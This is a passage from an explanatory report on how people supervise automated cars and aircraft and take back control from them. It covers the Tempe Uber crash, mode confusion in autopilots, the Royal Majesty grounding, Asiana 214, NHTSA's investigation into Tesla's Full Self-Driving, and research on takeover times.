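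Eye tracking partly supported the self-reports. In the 24 seconds around the moment another car cut in, drivers who reported more mind wandering looked back from the mirrors to the road ahead less consistently. But how orderly their scanning was did not predict how fast they took over a few minutes later. Drivers who had learned how the system worked took over faster (a median of 2.1 seconds) than those who had learned its limits (2.8 seconds).

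### Drivers asleep at the wheel

In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the transport secretary what regulators were doing about drivers who fall asleep in Teslas, whose systems require them to stay attentive. His letter cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

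One car owner in Wyoming told Cowboy State Daily that he sometimes dozes off by accident and that the car's alarms wake him up (*Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*, 2026). He gave the interview while the car was driving him home.

Accounts like these show that some people sleep while the car steers, but they are almost no help in estimating how many. If one sleeping driver in ten ends up in an online video, 43 videos represent 430 cases, but if only one in a thousand does, they represent 43,000. Calculating a rate from either number would also require knowing how many hours people spent driving with the system on.

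The videos do not show a trend either. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that 17 of the 43 were posted in 2026, but the events may have happened earlier, and people film a subject more when it is in the news. It can also be unclear which system the car was using. Carscoops could not tell whether the Tesla in one widely shared clip from 2026 was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot.

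A less obvious bias is that longer sleeps are more likely to be seen and filmed. People also fall asleep while driving by hand, but an ordinary car soon leaves its lane and the episode ends, often badly. With lane centring, the driver may sleep for minutes. If a doze lasts three seconds in an ordinary car and three minutes in one with lane centring, a passing motorist is 60 times as likely to see the second, even if drivers nod off equally often in both. The videos are therefore poor evidence that automation makes people fall asleep, although it may do so.

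Opinion surveys cannot fill the gap. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 30% of more than 1,000 transport specialists named misunderstanding or misuse of these systems as the leading cause of safety problems. The brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. It measured specialists' beliefs, which may depend on widely reported incidents.

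Interviews are more useful for learning what misuse looks like. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone and found that over-reliance and complacency were common themes. But to qualify, participants only had to drive a car with at least three assistance features, and some had barely used them. Several complaints about lost skill concerned parking aids. One man recalled that his wife could not reverse-park properly in a loan car without a reversing camera.

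### The Tempe crash

The fullest record of one person failing to supervise a self-driving car comes from a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was designed to drive itself along mapped routes, but an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. A camera filmed the employee throughout the trip.

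The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) analyses where the car's operator looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. This was about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

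| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve and predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop it in time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and withholds braking for one second | Still looking down |
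| 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. This operator was looking down for that whole period and looked up about a second after it ended.

The car gave the safety driver no useful warning. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. Uber had also limited emergency braking to cases where it could prevent a crash entirely, and delayed it by a second to reduce false alarms. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations that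 assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its braking system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The design of the job made the operator's lapse more likely and more dangerous. She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the system driving. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, with a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. The operator was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, but she had to look away from the road to record an event. There was also no longer a colleague beside her to notice if she used a phone.

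She could still respond when the car prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the job also required her to notice, without any prompt, dangers that the car had missed.

Uber could have checked the cabin video and found out that she was not doing this, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones through such reviews. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because Uber mostly checked people already under suspicion, we can't tell from the 18 cases how common phone use was, but Uber should have responded to them by looking at everyone else. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. Uber had never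 reprimanded her, and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB said the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency."

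The glance record shows how little the driver watched the road, but not how much of her inattention the automation caused. She had put the phone in place before setting off, and the NTSB had no comparable record of her driving by hand. The case for blaming the automation depends on other research, such as the IIHS trials, which observed the same people driving with and without it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

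## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

The operator in Tempe was looking down when the pedestrian came into view, so closer monitoring might have prevented the crash. But automation can surprise even a supervisor who is looking in the right place.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the wheel that sets the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet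 at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled the aircraft at about 5,500 feet.

The captain was watching the altitude, and the cockpit display showed the mode change, but nobody can read a display and stop a moving hand in a tenth of a second.

### Kinds of surprise

Some surprises happen because the person supervising the automation doesn't know which mode is active. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The French investigators thought the crew most likely wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. The autopilot was in a mode in which the same knob set the rate of descent, so "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute.

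A mode can also change without a command, as it did on the MD-88, or because of an unintended command. Some Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* had accidentally switched the automation off while turning the wheel slightly to show their hands were on it. One found it "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot".

Automation may reach a limit silently, as BlueCruise does when it approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 mph with no change of mode.

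Automation sometimes surprises people by responding correctly to something they cannot see. Suppose a car brakes on what looks like a clear stretch of motorway because its radar has detected a vehicle braking hard in front of the van ahead. A driver who takes this for a false alarm may press the accelerator and override a correct response.

These problems need different remedies. A clearer mode display might have prevented the crash near Strasbourg, but it would not have helped the BlueCruise driver. Nor would it help the driver behind the van, who needs to know why the car is braking.

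### Two state machines

In all these cases, the person's understanding of the machine differs from how it actually works. Two groups of researchers developed ways to check for such differences by computer. They describe the automation as a state machine, a list of states and the events that move it from one to another. They describe the user's understanding as a second state machine, feed both the same events, and search for a point where the two differ.

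For example, a car might have one button that turns on both speed control and lane centring. Pressing the brake turns both off. If the cameras lose the lane lines, lane centring turns off but speed control stays on. The table shows which of the car's three states each event leads to.

| Current state | Driver presses the button | Driver brakes | Lane lines disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Both on | Manual | Manual |
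| Both on | Both on | Manual | Speed only |
| Speed only | Both on | Manual | Speed only |

Suppose the driver thinks of the system as either on or off. The driver's mental model then has only the first two states, and neither changes when the lane lines disappear.

To run the two together, start with both in manual, try every event, and do the same from each new pair of states that turns up. There are six conceivable pairs, but only three can occur:

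| The car's state | The driver's belief | Agreement | How the pair comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | Yes | At the start, or after braking |
| Both on | Both on | Yes | After pressing the button |
| Speed only | Both on | No | The lines disappear while both are on |

In the model, just two events produce the mismatch, and it lasts until the driver brakes or presses the button again. The car still holds its speed and its distance from the car ahead, so it feels much as it did before, but at 70 mph a slight error in heading can take it out of its lane within two seconds.

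A tone that sounds when lane centring disengages fixes the mismatch. The driver's model of the system gains a third state, "speed only", and the tone prompts the driver to switch to it at the same moment as the car. Running the two state machines together again produces three pairs of states, and in each pair the driver's belief matches the car's actual state.

This assumes that the driver hears the tone and knows what it means. If we add an event for a missed tone, the mismatch returns. A steady light on the steering wheel, lit only while the car is steering, would let the driver recover the next time they look at it.

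Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a general form of this check in 2002. It allows the user's version of the machine to be simpler than the machine itself, provided it keeps every distinction that matters for the task. For example, the driver of an automatic car does not need to know which gear it is in. In the example above, a driver who only needed to know whether the car was holding its speed could safely treat "both on" and "speed only" as the same state.

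Degani and Heymann look for three faults:

- **Error states:** the user's belief is wrong in a way that matters, as when the driver thinks the car is steering.
- **Blocking states:** the user can trigger a change without knowing it. A driver might not realise that going faster will end hands-free mode.
- **Augmenting states:** the user expects a change that the machine will not make, perhaps because the driver presses the button on a road where the system refuses to engage.

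### Searching an autopilot for surprises

Rushby applied the method to the MD-88 case. The autopilot's state consists of its pitch mode, which governs how the aircraft climbs or holds its altitude, and whether altitude capture is armed. The pilot's version records just one thing, whether the climb will stop at the selected altitude. The two agree as long as this holds:

climb will stop = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is "altitude capture")

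The autopilot disarms the altitude capture as soon as it starts levelling off. A program called Murφ ("Murphy") tried the possible sequences of events and found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds. In that sequence, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a rate of climb. This ends the levelling-off mode, and because the capture is no longer armed, the aircraft climbs with no altitude limit.

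Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had found this problem by examining a formal description by hand, and had proposed a repair. When Rushby added their repair to his model, Murφ found a second surprise. If the pilot set the aircraft to hold its current altitude partway up, the autopilot would no longer be set to capture its target altitude. Correcting that exposed a third surprise, involving a second press of the capture button during levelling-off. After another change, the search found no mismatches.

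The repairs are the best argument for the method. Each looked sensible, and people who knew the system well had proposed the first. A test pilot could have flown for days without trying the sequence that broke it.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether the capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the pilot's belief was correct after every action. This defence would be weaker in a car. A pilot about to press a button has a natural moment to check the light, but a driver whose lane centring has dropped out errs by not steering, and nothing prompts the driver to check. A tone or a vibration is safer because it doesn't depend on the driver looking.

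The method has limits. Nobody can read a pilot's understanding directly, so Rushby had to choose a plausible version, and he did not know whether his description of the autopilot matched the real one. A mismatch between the assumed understanding and the described autopilot shows that a person who thinks that way could be surprised, but not how often. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping a driver informed, but one that occurs on every trip could easily matter more than the other 51 together.

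### How often pilots are surprised

In an experiment published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip containing events designed to expose gaps in their understanding of the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations. They had difficulty in unusual situations with little time, when they had to predict what the system would do next or keep track of which mode it was in.

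Sarter and Woods chose those events because earlier surveys and incident reports had linked them to problems. The experiment therefore shows that qualified pilots have these gaps, but a normal flight might not expose them.

Pilots may not notice or understand the automation's mode even when it is displayed. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display, and they often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

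The best figures for routine flights come from *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017), a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots. The pilots each reported about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

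These figures suggest that surprise is common but seldom dangerous, which seems right for airliners, because they have two pilots and there is usually time at cruising altitude to sort out a misunderstanding. But the survey could count only surprises that pilots had noticed and remembered, so it would not include a mismatch that ended before anyone discovered it.

De Boer and Hurts conclude that surprises come from complex systems and interfaces rather than from errors in pilots' thinking. *Models of Automation surprise*, which de Boer wrote with Sidney Dekker, supports a similar view. It compares two models. In the first, individual pilots are judged against what they should have known. In the second, the "sensemaking" model, people act on a workable interpretation until something contradicts it. The survey data fitted the sensemaking model well. But the higher rate of surprises among less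 experienced pilots suggests that knowledge matters too, and a complex interface is presumably harder for the pilots who know it least.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

A change in how an automated system is working can go unnoticed for more than a day. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. The NTSB found that the cable to its GPS antenna came loose less than an hour later. Without satellite signals, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

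The unit signaled the change with a series of chirps that lasted about a second and sounded much like a wristwatch alarm, and it showed "DR" in small letters on its display. None of the officers noticed the change. The autopilot kept steering by the unit's positions as though they came from satellites.

The autopilot checked the GPS position against its own dead-reckoned position. Because the GPS unit was now dead-reckoning as well, the two agreed.

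The ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket about 34 hours after the cable failed, some 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. It had drifted off course by an average of only half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to notice by looking at the sea. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million.

The officers had conscientiously plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took each position from the same GPS unit. Comparing it with the separate radio navigation system on the bridge would have exposed the error. As the ship approached land, they also explained away evidence that should have worried them. The chief officer mistook a radar target for the buoy he was expecting, and the second officer told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not.

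The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, along with poor training and the design of the bridge system. This division of blame seems fair, because the quiet mode change created the false belief and poor cross-checking let it last for 34 hours.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to judge the descent themselves. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The NTSB's report describes how the crew lost automatic control of the speed:

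1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster.
2. The altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the autopilot started to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle, which controls engine power, into "hold". It stayed switched on but no longer controlled the speed.

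The pilot believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at its target of 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103 knots. The crew tried to climb away when they were less than 100 feet up, but the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot's belief was more dangerous because it was nearly right. In most circumstances, the 777's autothrottle does respond to a low speed, and it can switch itself on to do so, but it does not do this in "hold" mode. A test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration had raised concerns about the same behaviour years earlier, while evaluating the Boeing 787.

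Still, better monitoring could have saved this flight. The pilots had the airspeed on the displays in front of them and had time to see it falling. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of airspeed among the main causes. It listed the complexity of the automation, and the way Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it, as contributing factors. The pilots' trust in the autothrottle may also explain the poor monitoring.

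### Watching the road and still crashing

Testing whether expectation alone can cause a supervisor to fail requires making sure that the supervisor is looking. Victor and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a study on a Swedish test track. They had 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation, supervise a car that steered itself and followed another car at 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

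The test car braked by itself for the first 30 drivers, and only one of them had taken the wheel and steered before it did.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not respond to the obstacle. All of these drivers had been told to supervise the car, and a reminder appeared if they looked away for too long. Sixty also took a half-hour course, usually some days beforehand, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

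| Preparation | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and attention reminders | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Course and attention reminders | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Course, attention reminders and hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Total | 76 | 21 (28%) |

Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on group had their hands on the wheel. In interviews, drivers who crashed often said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. "At first I thought, no it might handle this," one recalled.

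Waiting to see what the car will do leaves a driver less time to brake. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 27 metres to stop under hard braking. To stop within the 58 metres, the driver must start braking within about 1.6 seconds, and one second of waiting uses up most of that time.

The paper describes all 21 drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the obstacle, but its detailed figures show that six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds. That leaves 15 of the 76 drivers, about one in five, who looked ahead throughout those seconds and still crashed.

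The other conclusions need more caution. The study had no group driving by hand, so we don't know how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation. The drivers also knew they were in a test, with two staff in the car and only a balloon or a bag in front of them. Some may have been less willing to swerve than on a real road, or more willing to let the test continue.

Each group also had only 30 drivers, so although the hands-on group crashed slightly more often, a hands-on rule might still prevent some crashes. The results do rule out that it prevents nearly all of them.

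In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) timed each step of 76 drivers' responses in this kind of test. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Those who reported high trust in the automation reacted later or not at all, and only they crashed. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just failed to brake may report high trust partly to explain the failure.

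### Poor visibility and late alerts

The tone in the lane-centring example sounds only if the car detects that the lane lines have gone. If glare or dust hides the road and the camera fails to recognise this, the tone doesn't sound.

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether this happened in Teslas using Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. This more detailed investigation can lead to a recall. By then, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) described the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn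 the driver appropriately".

The case now involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the regulator has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update to its detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

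The drivers were responsible for watching the road and could see the fog or glare for themselves, but drivers can't judge from their own view how well a camera is working. Low sun may blind a camera while the driver, behind a sun visor, sees the road well enough. A driver who clearly sees the vehicle ahead may then wait for the car to brake, as people did on the Swedish test track. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, raises the possibility that drivers did not know the system had reached its limit or that they had to intervene.

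This remains an allegation, and nine crashes cannot show how common the problem is. NHTSA thinks there may be more such crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying every crash in which the system was engaged. The regulator has not published what the nine drivers saw or where they were looking, so it is unclear how many were surprised and how many distracted.

The July letter requires Tesla to state the measurements that would help most: how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long after that it alerts the driver, and how long it then waits before disengaging. If recognition took two seconds and the alert took another one, a car at 70 mph would travel about 94 metres in poor visibility before the system alerted the driver.

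The form of the alert may also matter. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* ("NHTSA presses Tesla to hand over 'Radar Saves Us' document", on the Chinese technology site 快科技, 2026) reports, citing Electrek, that the investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver who is properly watching the road may miss a silent alert on the screen.

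## How quickly and how well can a person take back control?

When an alert sounds, or the driver notices a hazard without one, the driver has to switch from supervising to driving. Takeover time runs from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual threshold for that input as 2 degrees of steering or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. The time budget is how long the driver has to take over before it is too late. Takeover quality is how safely the car moves after the first input: how close it comes to hitting something, how hard it brakes or swerves, and whether it stays in its lane.

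### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Suppose a car requests a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a broken-down lorry. One driver grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane without looking. Another checks the road and mirrors, then begins a smooth lane change three seconds after the request. The first driver has the shorter takeover time but may hit a car in the next lane.

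Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), whose meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* covers 129 studies, warn that several experiments found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. These tended to occur when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. In experiments that compared a small time budget with a large one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the larger budget. They may use that time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slower takeover can be better.

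The first input doesn't get the car past the lorry, so the budget also has to cover the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore divide it in two:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

On average, across ten experiments that recommended a time budget, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to take over, which left them another 6 seconds of the budget.

That buffer may still be too short. In eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list in their review, the recommended time budget was the longest one tested or longer, so those experiments could not show where the benefit stops. Liang and colleagues argue that a very long budget does harm, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm, but they do not specify how long is too long.

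### The distances at 70 mph

The braking distance of 70 metres in the first section's example comes from the formula v²/(2a), where v is the speed (31.3 metres per second) and a is the deceleration (7 metres per second squared). Every second of delay adds 31 metres.

At night, an unlit obstacle may come into view only when the headlights reach it. When IIHS first rated headlights, in 2016, the best low beams lit a straight road for nearly 120 metres and the worst for about 40. If the driver first sees an obstacle at distance D and brakes after a delay of d seconds, the car reaches it at a speed of:

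√(v² − 2a(D − vd))

If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops in time. The table uses D = 120 metres.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 31 m | 101 m | Stops in time |
| 2.5 s | 78 m | 148 m | 44 mph |
| 7 s | 219 m | 289 m | 70 mph |

A driver can wait at most 1.6 seconds before braking and still avoid a collision. A driver who waits 2.5 seconds hits the obstacle at 44 mph, because a car loses much of its speed in the last few metres of braking. With the worst headlights, even a driver who braked instantly would hit it at 46 mph.

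Experimenters most often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. To allow a driver all seven seconds and then room to brake, the car would have to detect an obstacle from 289 metres away, more than twice the range of the best low beams tested.

### How long drivers take when the car asks

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 people. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

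The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the influences. Its baseline is an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request, no other traffic to consider, and a driver doing a visual task without holding anything. Each other row changes one condition from this baseline.

| Condition | Estimated average | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s | 67 m |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 or above | 1.62 s | 51 m |
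| Other traffic to consider | 2.58 s | 81 m |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 s | 85 m |
| Little urgency | 3.43 s | 107 m |

In direct comparisons within experiments, using a handheld device delayed the takeover even more, by 1.33 seconds on average. The driver has to put the device down or hold it out of the way before steering, and moving the arms can take longer than understanding the request to take over.

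An average response time reveals little about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take back control. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of slow responses as is usual for reaction times, about one in twelve would have taken more than seven seconds. Some of them would have responded faster in danger, but the average doesn't show how many.

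Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when they are not rushed. In a simulator, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the automation while the car travelled at 70 mph. The simulator periodically prompted them to resume control, and they could wait until they felt it was safe. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when reading. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

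In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned against applying the short time limits used in emergency experiments to everyday handovers, such as leaving a motorway. Drivers given only seven seconds might swerve or brake harshly when there was no hazard to avoid, endangering other road users.

The manoeuvre the driver has to make after the request also matters. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 drivers respond to six takeover requests in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed or stopped car blocking a lane. Before each takeover, the driver was doing nothing else, having a conversation or doing a spoken memory exercise. The manoeuvre, measured from the driver's first input until they had stopped or got past the hazard,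 took about 15 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the car.

The conversation and the memory exercise made no clear difference to that duration, but the experiment could not rule out an effect of about two seconds in either direction. It also did not measure how long drivers took to make the first input, which is where distraction would probably do the most harm. The result suggests that a fixed buffer will be too short for some hazards even if the driver's mind is fairly clear. It doesn't suggest that texting is safe, because both tasks left the eyes and hands free.

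All of these requested takeovers resemble those at Level 3.

### How simulators bias the figures

Nearly all of the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, which distort takeover times in both directions.

Participants in these studies know that something will happen, and many get practice at taking over. Drivers in the meta-analysis responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. A driver who last had to take over three months ago has had no such practice. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study of takeover requests, acknowledges that some participants could roughly predict when the next request would come, and that real drivers might respond more slowly.

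Averages also leave out people who never respond, since they have no takeover time. A system could therefore have an excellent average even if half of drivers ignored it completely.

But participants may feel less need to hurry in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people driving a Tesla on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. An iPad beside the instruments displayed the requests.

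| Setting | Drivers | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 26 | 4.56 s | 1.97–25.75 s |
| Motorway | 12 | 3.08 s | 1.21–15.41 s |

The motorway drivers took back control faster than the simulator drivers, but being on a real road may not be the only reason. They had taken extra driver training and used driver assistance before. They could also take over with the brake, the wheel or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. Although the Tesla's system was Level 2, the iPad's requests made the task more like Level 3.

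Eriksson and colleagues argue that simulators still reproduce the pattern of response times, because the simulator and road times had a correlation of 0.97. However, they sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation shows that both settings produced many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that a person who is slow in a simulator is also slow on the road.

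Reports from companies testing self-driving cars give even shorter times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars. But test drivers are paid to watch for failures, so this is probably close to the best people can do. Simulator studies seem more reliable for showing what slows drivers down, such as holding a phone, than for setting a time budget to the nearest second.

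### When nobody asks the driver to take over

Drivers using Level 2 automation often get no request to take over, but only 34 of the 520 average takeover times in the meta-analysis came from takeovers without one. In experiments that compared takeovers with and without a request, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when they got one.

In the table above, Level 2 drivers react half a second faster than Level 3 drivers. Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road, and in an experiment they mostly do. But the comparison covers only drivers who noticed the problem. On the Swedish test track, 21 of 76 supervising drivers hit the obstacle, and an average reaction time would not have shown many of those crashes.

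Level 2 drivers also respond more slowly than people driving by hand. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found that manual drivers responded to sudden events in about one second, while drivers using adaptive cruise control or assisted steering took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer to respond to a sudden failure. At 70 mph, a car travels another 34 to 47 metres in that extra time. The manual and automated figures come from different experiments with different events, but they support the prediction, based on Bainbridge's argument, that people respond less well after a period of automation.

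Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. The cars carried openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either control the car or just record while the manufacturer's system drives. The researchers excluded takeovers for planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206.

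When drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, though typically only 0.08 seconds before. In many of these cases, the driver's brake press probably switched the system off. The recordings show what the car did next but not when the driver first noticed a problem, so they can't provide a takeover time.

The main measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

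Arithmetic explains some of this. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces c.

1. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, so s′ = −c.
2. Braking reduces the closing speed, so c′ = −b.
3. The rate of change of s/c is therefore (s′c − sc′)/c², which equals −1 + sb/c².
4. Time to collision starts to rise only when b is greater than c²/s.

Steady braking at just over half that rate, or just over c²/(2s), is enough to avoid a collision. Suppose a driver is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and the lorry holds its speed, the gap stops shrinking at 6.7 metres. Before that, the time to collision falls to 3 seconds, so by Wang and Zhou's measure the situation got worse after the takeover, even though the driver's response was adequate.

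The researchers separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds at some point after the takeover, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. In about 30%, the recorded data on the vehicle ahead were missing, late or inconsistent with the video. This would be a silent failure, in which the driver gets no takeover request, although the recordings don't show which component caused it.

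People who install openpilot are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. The collection also contains only takeovers, so it leaves out cases where a driver should have intervened but didn't.

### Control stays unsteady after the hands return

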